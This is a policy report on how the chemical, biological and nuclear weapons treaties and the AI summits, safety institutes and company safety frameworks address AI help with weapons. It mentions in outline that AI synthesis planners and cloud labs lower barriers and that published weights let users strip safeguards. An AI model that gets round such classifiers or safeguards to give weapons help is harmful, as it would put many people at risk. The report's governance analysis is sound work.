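# Arms-control diplomacy and international AI governance on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons risk

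## The weapons treaties, the AI institutions and the risk they share

Weapons of mass destruction (WMD) are nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments have outlawed or restricted them in stages since the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The three main treaties today are the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). A separate group of institutions has formed around artificial intelligence since 2023. It consists of a series of international summits, government bodies that test advanced AI models, and safety policies that AI companies write for themselves.

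The weapons treaties and the AI institutions share the risk that a model that can explain chemistry or biology to a student may also be able to explain it to someone who wants to kill people. Diplomats negotiated the treaties decades before such models existed, and the AI institutions have no powers under any of the treaties. AI companies usually call the subject "CBRN", a label that covers radiological weapons as well as chemical, biological and nuclear ones.

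### The nuclear and chemical treaties

The NPT, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and bars every other member from acquiring nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance by inspecting nuclear material. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Nuclear inspection is feasible largely because a bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which are hard to produce and which inspectors can measure.

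The CWC has 193 member states and has been enforced since it took effect in 1997 by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The OPCW verifies the destruction of old stockpiles and inspects ordinary chemical plants. Its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports 200 industry inspections in 39 countries during 2025, 130 of them at general chemical plants outside the treaty's three lists of controlled substances. For 2025, the OPCW (2024) planned 471 fixed-term posts, including 103 for inspection teams. Inspectors may normally serve no more than seven years, so the organisation loses experienced staff, although member states have lately allowed it to rehire some of them.

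The OPCW's staff can do very little about suspected violations unless a member asks them to act. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection", but no state has done so, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Nor has any state asked for the treaty's formal investigation of alleged use. Governments have preferred less formal missions, set up case by case, in Syria, Ukraine, Britain and a few other places. When allegations of chemical attacks came out of Sudan's civil war, the Director-General told member states that the secretariat had "no authority to act on its own initiative". In 2018 members gave the secretariat a standing mandate to name the perpetrators of attacks in Syria, but it would need a new decision to do the same anywhere else.

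Money is the more immediate limit. The OPCW (2025) adopted a budget of €82.9 million for 2026. Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that a quarter of it was missing by late November 2026, largely because the United States had not paid its full share. The new Director-General told staff that operational activities would pause in December. A month earlier, Koblentz (2026) had written in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. Any proposal to give the OPCW duties over AI has to take into account that it cannot currently pay for the duties it already has.

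### The biological treaty

Inspectors have far less to count when they look for bacteria and viruses than when they look for plutonium. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's background paper on the convention (2025) describes biological weapons as "relatively easy to develop, transfer and conceal" compared with the other kinds. Yet the BWC, in force since 1975, has the weakest means of checking compliance of the three treaties. Its members promise never to develop, produce or keep biological weapons or help anyone else acquire them, and to take any measures necessary to prevent their development at home, but no international organisation checks that they do.

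The convention has the Implementation Support Unit instead, an office at the UN in Geneva that prepares meetings, collects reports and helps states write their laws. In 2022 the members agreed to enlarge it from three people to four. *Biological Weapons Convention* (2022), an introductory guide with figures updated to September 2024, puts the annual budget at just over $2.1 million. The OPCW's is more than forty times as large. Membership does not explain the difference. The unit counted 189 member states in September 2025, while *Biological weapons and health security threats*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, gives 190.

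Members do have an annual exchange of information about their high-security laboratories, vaccine plants, disease outbreaks and past weapons programmes. As of September 2025, the most reports submitted in one year was 113, from about three in five members. The unit has no mandate to check whether a report is true. A state that suspects a violation can call for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia, China, the United States, Britain and France can each veto an investigation.

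Members have tried to fix this before, negotiating a binding protocol for the treaty through the 1990s until the talks collapsed in 2001. A working group has been trying again since 2023, on seven subjects including verification and a mechanism for scientific and technological advice. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports by the analyst Richard Guthrie, shows how slow the work is. On the second day of the August 2026 session, the chair announced that delegates had provisionally agreed 90.6 per cent of the draft text. But the group decides by consensus, so one objection can hold up a paragraph, and the provisional agreements lapse if members can't agree on the whole text. Iran and Russia had objected in earlier sessions, and in August the United States raised difficulties over funding and the phrase "legally binding". NTI's *Biological Risks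 Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, records progress on the science mechanism and continued deadlock over export controls. The group's last scheduled session opens on 7 December 2026, before a full review of the treaty in 2027.

The chair opened the August session by pointing to reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. The proposed science mechanism matters because it would give the BWC a regular source of expert advice, as the OPCW already has in its Scientific Advisory Board. The OPCW's Director-General set up a temporary working group on AI under that board in December 2024.

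The BWC may well have helped limit the spread of biological weapons. Guthrie accepts the usual complaint that it lacks institutions, but observes that these weapons did not spread over the past half-century as many commentators had feared, and he gives the convention much of the credit. It is hard to test how much it deserves, since nobody can observe the same period without it.

### The general purpose criterion

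Both conventions contain a rule that keeps them relevant to AI despite their age. Under this rule, the general purpose criterion, the ban depends on an agent's intended use more than on its name. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), which the World Federation of United Nations Associations wrote for students, states that any chemical intended as a weapon counts as a chemical weapon, whether or not it is on the treaty's lists. The lists help determine how strictly inspectors monitor particular chemicals. The BWC applies a similar test to microbes and toxins, banning types and quantities that have no peaceful justification.

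In February 2026, five European governments announced that they had concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny died of poisoning with epibatidine, a toxin that originally comes from a frog. The OPCW's head replied that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people through its toxicity is a chemical weapon, regardless of its origin or how it was made. The BWC could also apply to the toxin. By the same reasoning, a new molecule proposed by an AI model will fall under the ban as soon as someone produces it as a weapon, without any treaty amendment. This criterion does not settle how far governments must control the software that proposed the molecule.

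### The United Nations bodies

Several UN organs work alongside the treaties. The Security Council, which has fifteen members, can bind every state unless a permanent member vetoes the decision. In 2004 it used that power to adopt resolution 1540, which requires all states to use their own laws and controls to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups. The resolution is the closest thing in international law to a general duty to prevent the kind of misuse that worries AI companies.

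All 193 UN members sit on the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security. Each member has one vote, and there is no veto. The resolutions the committee sends to the full Assembly are recommendations, so a vote there shows which states agree with each other but doesn't oblige any of them to act.

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs runs the meetings and supports the Secretary-General's Mechanism, under which the Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged chemical or biological attack. Two research institutes, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva and the UN Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI) in Turin, can do research, hold meetings and give advice. UNICRI approaches the subject through crime and terrorism. A good deal of talk between rival powers also happens outside official channels,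 in "track II" dialogues among experts from different countries and in "track 1.5" dialogues, which officials join in a private capacity.

### The AI institutions

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Later summits took place in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. The host government chooses whom to invite, and the summits' declarations have no legal force. The first declaration listed biotechnology as an area of concern. The summits initially focused on "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but the agenda has since widened.

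Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley meeting, and other governments followed. These public bodies, staffed partly by technical specialists, test advanced models, often before release and usually by agreement with the company. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Neither government designed its institute as a licensing authority. An institute's influence depends on its findings and on whether ministers and companies act on them.

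Its basic tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do. For example, biologists might write questions about why a laboratory procedure has failed and compare the model's answers with those of trained virologists. A high score shows that the model has extensive knowledge, but not that it makes anyone more dangerous. To test that, evaluators try to measure uplift, the extra ability a person gains from the model compared with other sources. They could give two groups of volunteers the same harmless laboratory task, one with web search alone and the other with web search and the model, and measure how much further the second group gets. Whether such trials have found much uplift is disputed.

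Frontier developers, the companies that build these models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each has published a safety framework, a policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. A typical clause is roughly that if tests suggest a model could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, the company will not release it without filters on its answers and stronger protection against theft. The company sets the threshold, does much of the testing and can rewrite the document. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish such a framework but leaves most of the content to them.

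Developers can nevertheless change a model or cut off a user within hours, which no treaty body can do. They lose most of this power when they publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone can then run a copy and try to remove the safeguards.

A detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon would itself be useful to an attacker, a problem known as an information hazard. Companies and institutes therefore publish summaries and withhold the details. Diplomats who want to judge the danger for themselves may have to rely heavily on claims they can't check, from companies and governments that are not always on good terms with the diplomats' own governments.

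### Three questions that sound alike

"AI and weapons of mass destruction" can mean at least three things, and much confusion comes from mixing them up. *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, 2025) separates the main ones, with a section each on chemical weapons, biological weapons, conventional military uses and nuclear decision-making.

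The uplift tests and the CBRN clauses in company frameworks cover AI that helps someone make a weapon. That user may be a terrorist, a lone individual or a state with a covert programme. The model is usually a civilian product that millions of people use for other things.

Military uses of AI in weapons and command systems range from target selection by drones and software that advises commanders to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack and carry launch orders. Governments choose to install this technology, and filters on public chatbots don't affect it. The arguments about it concern the laws of war, reliability and human control. Reinhold and colleagues note that states that have joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review the legality of new weapons, though lawyers disagree on whether that duty extends to software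 that only gives advice.

AI could help verify treaties. Inspectors have more material than they can read. In January 2026, for example, Syria gave the OPCW more than 50,000 pages on its former chemical weapons programme, and software might speed up sorting them. The OPCW's steps so far are modest. In 2025 it introduced an AI-supported platform that scans publications, patents and news for technology its inspectors could use.

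An agreement on one of these questions is weak evidence that states will agree on the others. Two nuclear powers may both want a human to authorise any launch, since neither gains from an accident, but still refuse to let outsiders examine their companies' AI models or their biological laboratories.

There are five competing views on how to govern AI that helps someone make a weapon. Some argue that AI safety institutions should lead, because they and the developers can test and change the models. Others would put the weapons treaties in charge, since these already bind nearly every state and cover agents not yet invented. A third group wants a forum of all UN members, objecting that a few rich countries and companies should not decide how to handle a danger to everyone. A more modest proposal is to link the existing institutions, so that findings about models reach the people who run the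 treaties. Others argue that international control should stay limited, with national governments and developers taking most of the responsibility.

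## The view that AI safety institutions should lead

The argument for putting AI developers and AI safety institutes in charge is mainly practical. Before a model is released, its developer can examine and change it, and institutes can test it if the developer gives them access. The treaty bodies have no right to see the model.

Weapons expertise is moving to the companies as well. Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, describes an Anthropic advertisement for a policy manager on chemical weapons and high-yield explosives, which required at least five years' experience in defence against them. OpenAI reportedly advertised a very similar post covering biological and chemical risks. People with that background used to work for defence ministries, national laboratories or international security bodies. Government institutes can also hire staff with security clearances, which helps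 when a test involves secret weapons research.

Another argument for this view is that companies can act faster than treaty bodies. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards against chemical and biological misuse as a precaution, before its tests had settled whether the models were dangerous enough to need them. The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate programs that read questions and answers and block the worrying ones. Anthropic needed no outside agreement to do this, whereas the BWC's working group has spent three years on a text that any one member can block. In a post on the third version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first version in September 2023. California, New York and the European Union later moved to require such documents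 by law, so on this account company practice serves as an early version of regulation.

Supporters of this view can still see a role for the treaties. The BWC and the CWC can determine what is illegal, while the people who can act on a model decide when it is too dangerous to release.

### Chemical and biological weapons in the summit texts

Governments have held four summits at which they could have asked AI safety institutions to lead on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons risk. At the first, in November 2023, they issued *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), in which they said they were "especially concerned" about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration does not mention weapons or the treaties that ban them.

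They went much further in Seoul in May 2024. Leaders signed a general declaration with an annex on the science of AI safety, published by the Australian government as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The next day, ministers agreed a longer text, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They recognised that a model could pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. They also affirmed the importance of acting consistently with the CWC, the BWC and Security Council resolution 1540, all of which they named.

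A summit has once connected frontier AI to the weapons treaties, but only loosely. Ministers treated the treaties as law that states should keep obeying, and they gave the OPCW and the BWC's meetings nothing new to do. They affirmed the "unique role" of AI safety institutes when they turned to the practical work of sharing test data and writing guidelines. The passage on weapons also omits nuclear and radiological ones, and it covers terrorists and other private groups but not governments with secret programmes.

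Ministers planned to work with companies on thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe if nobody reduced them. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris. In *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government presented the plan as the first agreement of its kind. It said the thresholds would cover, for example, models that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons.

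The day before the ministers finished, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists them. Nine are American, and the others include Mistral AI from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu.ai from China. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. If a company could not keep a risk below its threshold, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

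The commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), do not mention chemical or biological weapons. Their one indirect link to the treaties is a clause saying that thresholds should align with the international agreements that a company's home government has joined. All the home governments belong to both the BWC and the CWC, so a company could read the clause as including both treaties. But neither treaty contains anything like a capability threshold to align with.

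The weapons language disappears from the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), issued in Paris. The statement also lacks the shared thresholds that ministers had hoped to have ready, and its signatories only "note" the companies' voluntary commitments. An opening line limits the statement to civil uses of AI, but that can't explain the omission. A chatbot that a terrorist consults is a civil product, and according to the same line, earlier summits, including Seoul, had the same limit.

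The declaration from New Delhi's AI Impact Summit (2026) is mostly about access to AI, skills, energy and economic growth. In a short passage on security, governments recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" along with technical solutions and suitable policy. The CWC, the BWC and resolution 1540 do not appear in this declaration or in the Paris text.

| Text | Date | Signatories | Wording on weapons |
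|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China; New Zealand joined later | "Biotechnology" only |
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU | General language on AI safety |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | 16 companies | None; an indirect reference to international agreements |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU; not China | Chemical and biological weapons, the CWC, the BWC and resolution 1540 |
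| Paris statement | February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission; not the United States or Britain | None |
| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, including the United States, Britain, China, Russia and Iran | None |

(Counts for New Delhi differ a little. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), for instance, has 91 countries and organisations.)

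China signed the summit texts at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi but not the ministers' text in Seoul in 2024, and Russia signed only in New Delhi. Neither has therefore agreed in a summit text to any wording on AI and chemical or biological weapons, although both are parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention. Britain and the United States, by contrast, signed the Seoul text, which contains specific wording on these weapons. They did not sign the Paris statement but did sign in New Delhi.

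It seems more likely that later hosts left out the weapons language than that governments rejected it. France and India had both signed the Seoul ministers' text before holding their own summits, and neither has disowned it. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that India deliberately shifted the emphasis from frontier risks to development and practical uses. The host's choice of theme explains the change at least as well as the size of the group does, and four summits are too few to show that a large group can agree only on vague language.

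The Seoul statement's plan for thresholds shared among governments dropped out of the summits' declarations, and companies went on to write their own. Dropping the plan changed nobody's legal duties, because the statement never created any. The next summit, which Switzerland will hold in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust", may not revive the plan. La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) lists the summit's two priorities as AI for innovation and social progress, and reliable and responsible development. When the Swiss minister Albert Rösti announced the dates, the threats he listed were arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Reliable development could easily include protection against weapons misuse, but somebody would have to put it on the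 agenda.

### Company thresholds and government tests

There are no shared thresholds, so the ones that matter are in the companies' own frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two for weapons. A model crosses the first if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them to catastrophic effect. It crosses the second if it could replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

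For the first threshold, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving the protections it introduced in 2025. These include the classifiers, rewards for outsiders who find ways around them, exemptions for vetted users, and security against theft of the model's weights. For the second, it plans to apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses and to advise policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats. It recommends that the industry as a whole adopt stricter safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat.

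OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a similar structure. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that developers typically plan tests during training, before release and afterwards. It found mainly an intention among developers to explore outside oversight.

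None of these thresholds is a number that an outsider could check. Someone inside the company has to decide whether the help a model gives is "significant", and Anthropic admits this has proved harder than it expected. Its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time the trial ended. This somewhat weakens the practical case, because developers have the best access to the models and still can't say with confidence whether a threshold has been crossed.

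Vagueness also makes it hard to hold a company to its promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses twelve developers, concludes that their commitments are often too loose for an outsider to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it has kept them. The median framework scores about 18 per cent, while a company that adopted the best current practice of all its peers would score 54 per cent. The scores measure the documents rather than the quality of the safeguards, so a company with a poor framework might still have good filters, but outsiders would have little way of knowing.

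Coverage is also uneven. Sofi complains that developers have concentrated on engineered pandemics and given much less systematic attention to chemical attacks and radiological devices, which are less destructive but more accessible. Anthropic's thresholds partly support this criticism. They cover chemical weapons as well as biological ones, but only if the damage could be catastrophic. In 2025 the company added a threshold for helping moderately resourced state programmes with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) development. The current thresholds include no separate one for nuclear or radiological weapons.

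Government institutes could correct some of this, since they are independent of the companies and can compare different developers' models, but their access depends largely on the companies' goodwill. Under the Seoul commitments, a company should consider results from outside evaluators and governments "as appropriate", and should share sensitive details with "trusted actors", including its home government. The US government is the home government for nine of the sixteen original signatories. If the Kenyan or Indonesian health ministry wanted to know what a test of one of those companies' models had found, it would have to ask the US government or the company, and neither would have to answer.

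The institutes have their own network, which ten members launched in San Francisco in November 2024, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024). The ten are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. NIST, the American standards agency, announced that they presented the findings of a first joint testing exercise and a joint statement on assessing risks at the launch. China, India and Russia are not members, nor is any country in Latin America.

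In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) pointed out the omission. The British government, which took over as coordinator, said in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the change reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name is weak evidence of what the network does, since measurement can still include measuring dangerous abilities.

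The network's output is better evidence. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first guidance document, which members completed around a meeting in Seoul that year. The guidance covers choosing tests, making results comparable and drawing out a model's full ability. It is useful for any kind of test, but it does not set up a way to pool findings about weapons. In a companion piece, Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible but would withhold sensitive material such as CBRN test questions. The precaution is sensible, but it means that countries outside the network can learn from it how to run a good test, and very little about what its members' weapons tests have found.

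### Anthropic's pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026, five days after the New Delhi summit ended, Anthropic replaced a well-known promise in its safety framework. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The new version separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promised to follow its recommendations for the industry if its competitors did not.

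Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions was a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also cited ambiguous tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements at the highest levels that no company could meet by itself. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive saying more bluntly that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

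Anthropic still promises to hold back a "highly capable" model in two cases. If it has a clear lead over its rivals, it will wait until it can make a strong case for safety. It will also wait if all its relevant rivals have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. But the company defines "highly capable" by a model's ability to automate AI research, not by its ability to help with weapons, so a model that crossed only the chemical and biological thresholds would trigger neither promise. The compulsory outside review of Anthropic's risk reports depends on the same definition, so such a model would not trigger that either, although a trust that helps oversee the company can ask for a review at any time.

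For weapons, Anthropic still commits to keeping its filters and other protections, but it has dropped its commitment to stop if those prove inadequate. It can still pause whenever it sees fit, as it clarified in April 2026. That freedom is worth something, but every company has it. Developers' speed counts in their favour, but without asking anyone, the same people who could switch on safeguards could also rewrite the rule about stopping.

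Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. It is harder to say whether it also departed from the Seoul commitments. Anthropic was one of the sixteen companies that promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. They reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, provided they explained the changes publicly, and Anthropic has explained itself at length. Members of a treaty would have a meeting where they could argue the question, but there is no such meeting for the Seoul commitments.

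Other developers have made similar allowances for competition. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, then announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the danger, and keep its own safeguards more protective. These conditions make the provision better than a simple escape clause, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

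The new laws are a partial answer, because a company can't repeal them. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to show how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice. Sofi argues that such laws still fall far short, because the risk is serious enough that developers should hand their testing for weapons risks to outside experts with real authority. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report, welcomed the Seoul commitments in 2024 but added that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

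Anthropic's own reasoning supports much the same conclusion. Sofi quotes Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which argues that a company facing a collective action problem should, by its own logic, push for stronger regulation, and that Anthropic has so far done less than that logic requires. Anthropic does say in its current policy that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and judge their safety arguments, with countries harmonising their standards. That would leave developers and institutes with most of the technical work. Anthropic also concedes by this that a developer can't be relied on to maintain safety standards alone, especially when a rival has made no commitments.

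## The view that the weapons treaties should lead

People who want the weapons treaties to lead on AI argue that no single government can rewrite the BWC or the CWC, whereas Anthropic can change its safety framework whenever it chooses. Nearly every state, including the United States, China and Russia, has already accepted the bans as law. Kiribati joined the BWC in May 2025, the last Asia-Pacific country to do so, according to CBW Events. Only 27 countries and the EU signed the Seoul ministers' text, the one AI summit document that mentions chemical and biological weapons.

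Supporters can also argue that AI requires no new ban, because the general purpose criterion already covers weapons that an AI model helps to design. In a background note in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Richard Guthrie points out that the criterion extends the BWC's prohibition beyond finished weapons to materials and technologies.

The treaties can also govern private companies through national law. The CWC requires each member to forbid people and businesses on its territory to do what the treaty forbids the state to do. OPCW inspectors regularly visit commercial chemical plants, whose owners must report to a national authority under their own country's laws. Governments could bring AI developers under the treaties in much the same way. On this view, preventing AI misuse is part of meeting obligations that governments accepted decades ago, and the treaty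 bodies are the natural place to decide how to do it.

### The OPCW's working group on AI

The OPCW has done more than any other treaty body to study this question. In July 2024 its Director-General announced a temporary working group on AI, with a mandate for 2025. The group's fifteen members met twice in The Hague and once in Shanghai, and heard 26 presentations. The EU and the United States paid for the work, and China hosted the Shanghai meeting. China had not signed the ministers' text in Seoul, so the treaty involved a government that the summits had failed to bring in on this subject.

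The group's terms of reference required it to establish what AI newly makes possible in chemistry, what still limits it, and what besides the technology itself might speed up or slow down its adoption. For the CWC, the group had to identify warning signs that could reveal misuse, AI tools the OPCW could already use, and existing safeguards that could help. It also had to assess how the chemical industry will change and whether verification will become easier or harder. In their presentation of the results, *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, Hotchkiss and Mousannif stress that the group kept to scientific and technical analysis. It left political decisions to the Director-General and the member states.

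The group published its report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence*, in March 2026. One of its main subjects is synthesis-planning software, which proposes the steps for making a molecule, often by working backwards from the finished product. In the past, anyone who wanted to make a chemical warfare agent needed long practical experience as well as ingredients and equipment. The group found that AI tools can now take over part of the planning, which reduces the time and expertise that planning requires. This finding doesn't mean the ingredients or equipment are easier to get. Some vendors of this software do little or nothing to check who their users are, and people can run open-source versions on their own computers.

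The group also studied automated laboratories. Customers of a "cloud laboratory" send instructions over the internet, and robots at the provider's site carry out the experiment. The group cites RAND, an American research organisation, which counted 15 organisations that run such laboratories. In a "self-driving laboratory", software also chooses the next experiment based on the last one's results. Most automated laboratories are still in advanced research settings, but commercial versions are spreading.

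Someone who combined planning software with a remote laboratory could in principle design and make a complex molecule without touching any chemicals. Governments have traditionally looked for suspicious purchases of chemicals and equipment, which might reveal only part of such work. The group suggests that controls on who can log in, and records of the jobs they submit, could become a useful addition. This seems more promising for cloud laboratories than for software, because a laboratory with premises, staff and customer records is much easier for a government to regulate than a downloaded program.

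### The sixteen recommendations

The group agreed on sixteen recommendations by consensus.

| No. | Recommendation | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep monitoring AI after the group's mandate ends | Both |
| 2 | Monitor automated laboratories and learn to assess them | Both |
| 3 | Strengthen ties with UN bodies, AI safety initiatives and others | Both |
| 4 | Keep a list of companies selling AI tools for synthesis planning, and alert them to the risks | Misuse by others |
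| 5 | Build partnerships with AI developers, chemists, publishers and journals | Misuse by others |
| 6 | Draw up a list of signs of AI misuse | Misuse by others |
| 7 | Use AI to process the declarations that members submit | OPCW's own use |
| 8 | Look for other uses of AI in verification | OPCW's own use |
| 9 | Assess or develop AI models for detecting and identifying chemicals | OPCW's own use |
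| 10 | Hire data scientists and software engineers | OPCW's own use |
| 11 | Train inspectors with AI-supported virtual reality | OPCW's own use |
| 12 | Simulate chemical plants and accidents for training | OPCW's own use |
| 13 | Set up a secure chatbot for staff | OPCW's own use |
| 14 | Use AI to anticipate new chemical threats | OPCW's own use |
| 15 | Train member states in using AI and recognising misuse | Both |
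| 16 | Pair members that are advanced in AI with those that are not | Both |

Half of the recommendations concern the OPCW's own use of AI. Only three are mainly about misuse by others, and five cover both. This is partly because the organisation can install a chatbot if it has the money and its members don't object, but it can't order a software company to check its customers. The group accepts that policing the misuse of AI lies outside the OPCW's mandate, but would still like the organisation to play an active part, for example by contributing to certification standards for AI used in chemistry.

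The recommendations on companies therefore rely on persuasion. The OPCW would "attempt to raise awareness" among vendors of synthesis-planning tools and encourage better practice, paying special attention to tools that anyone can use without proving who they are. The group mentions measures that vendors could take, such as verifying users' identities and purposes, blocking attempts to design prohibited chemicals, and testing models for dangerous abilities before release. Frontier developers already do some of this. A small vendor of chemistry software may never have thought about it, so a letter from the OPCW could make a real difference, though the vendor would face no penalty for ignoring it.

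The vendor list is also aimed more at specialised chemistry software than at general chatbots. The group does discuss the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the forum's concern that general-purpose models could make chemical weapons easier to design. It would involve those companies mainly through the broader partnerships with AI developers, which would teach them about the CWC and the OPCW's work. The group does not propose that the companies share test results with the OPCW.

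The list of warning signs would be for national authorities. The group offers four possible examples: 

- someone acquires or makes toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason
- a user makes unusual queries on a synthesis-planning platform
- a user hides their identity while making sensitive queries
- someone rapidly develops new chemical ingredients

An inspector or a customs officer might notice the first. Evidence of the two kinds of suspicious query would normally be in a company's records, which an authority can't see unless the company reports it or the law gives the authority access. Rapid work on unfamiliar molecules is also routine at drug companies. To address some of these difficulties, the group suggests workshops with national experts and regular updates to the list. It does not propose requiring companies to report what they find, though the list would probably need such a requirement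 to be of much use.

The group concluded that no single, time-limited study could monitor the technology adequately, because it changes too quickly. The group's report was published twenty months after the Director-General announced the group, and AI companies release several generations of models in that time. The OPCW could now rely on assessments by its own staff, meetings of outside experts, small groups under its Scientific Advisory Board, or a mixture of these. All of them cost money, and the organisation's budget crisis makes it difficult to hire data scientists.

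### AI in the biological weapons meetings

The BWC has no scientific body that could carry out a similar study, but scientists have held a trial run of one. In February 2024 IAP, a worldwide network of science academies, brought 38 experts from 32 countries to Trieste to act as a scientific advisory body for the convention. The organisers chose AI as the topic. The participants concluded that AI's effects on biology needed continuous review.

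Outside experts continue to offer the members ideas. SIPRI (2026) suggests that AI could help with laboratory oversight, export controls and the annual exchange of information. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, published by UNIDIR, Khotcholava (2026) argues that measures to strengthen the treaty must cover AI-enabled risks along with threats to agriculture and materiel. In *Statement on Biological Weapons*, a civil society statement to the First Committee, Lentzos (2025) welcomed the renewed interest in verification, including AI-based approaches, but insisted that it must reinforce confidence and cooperation.

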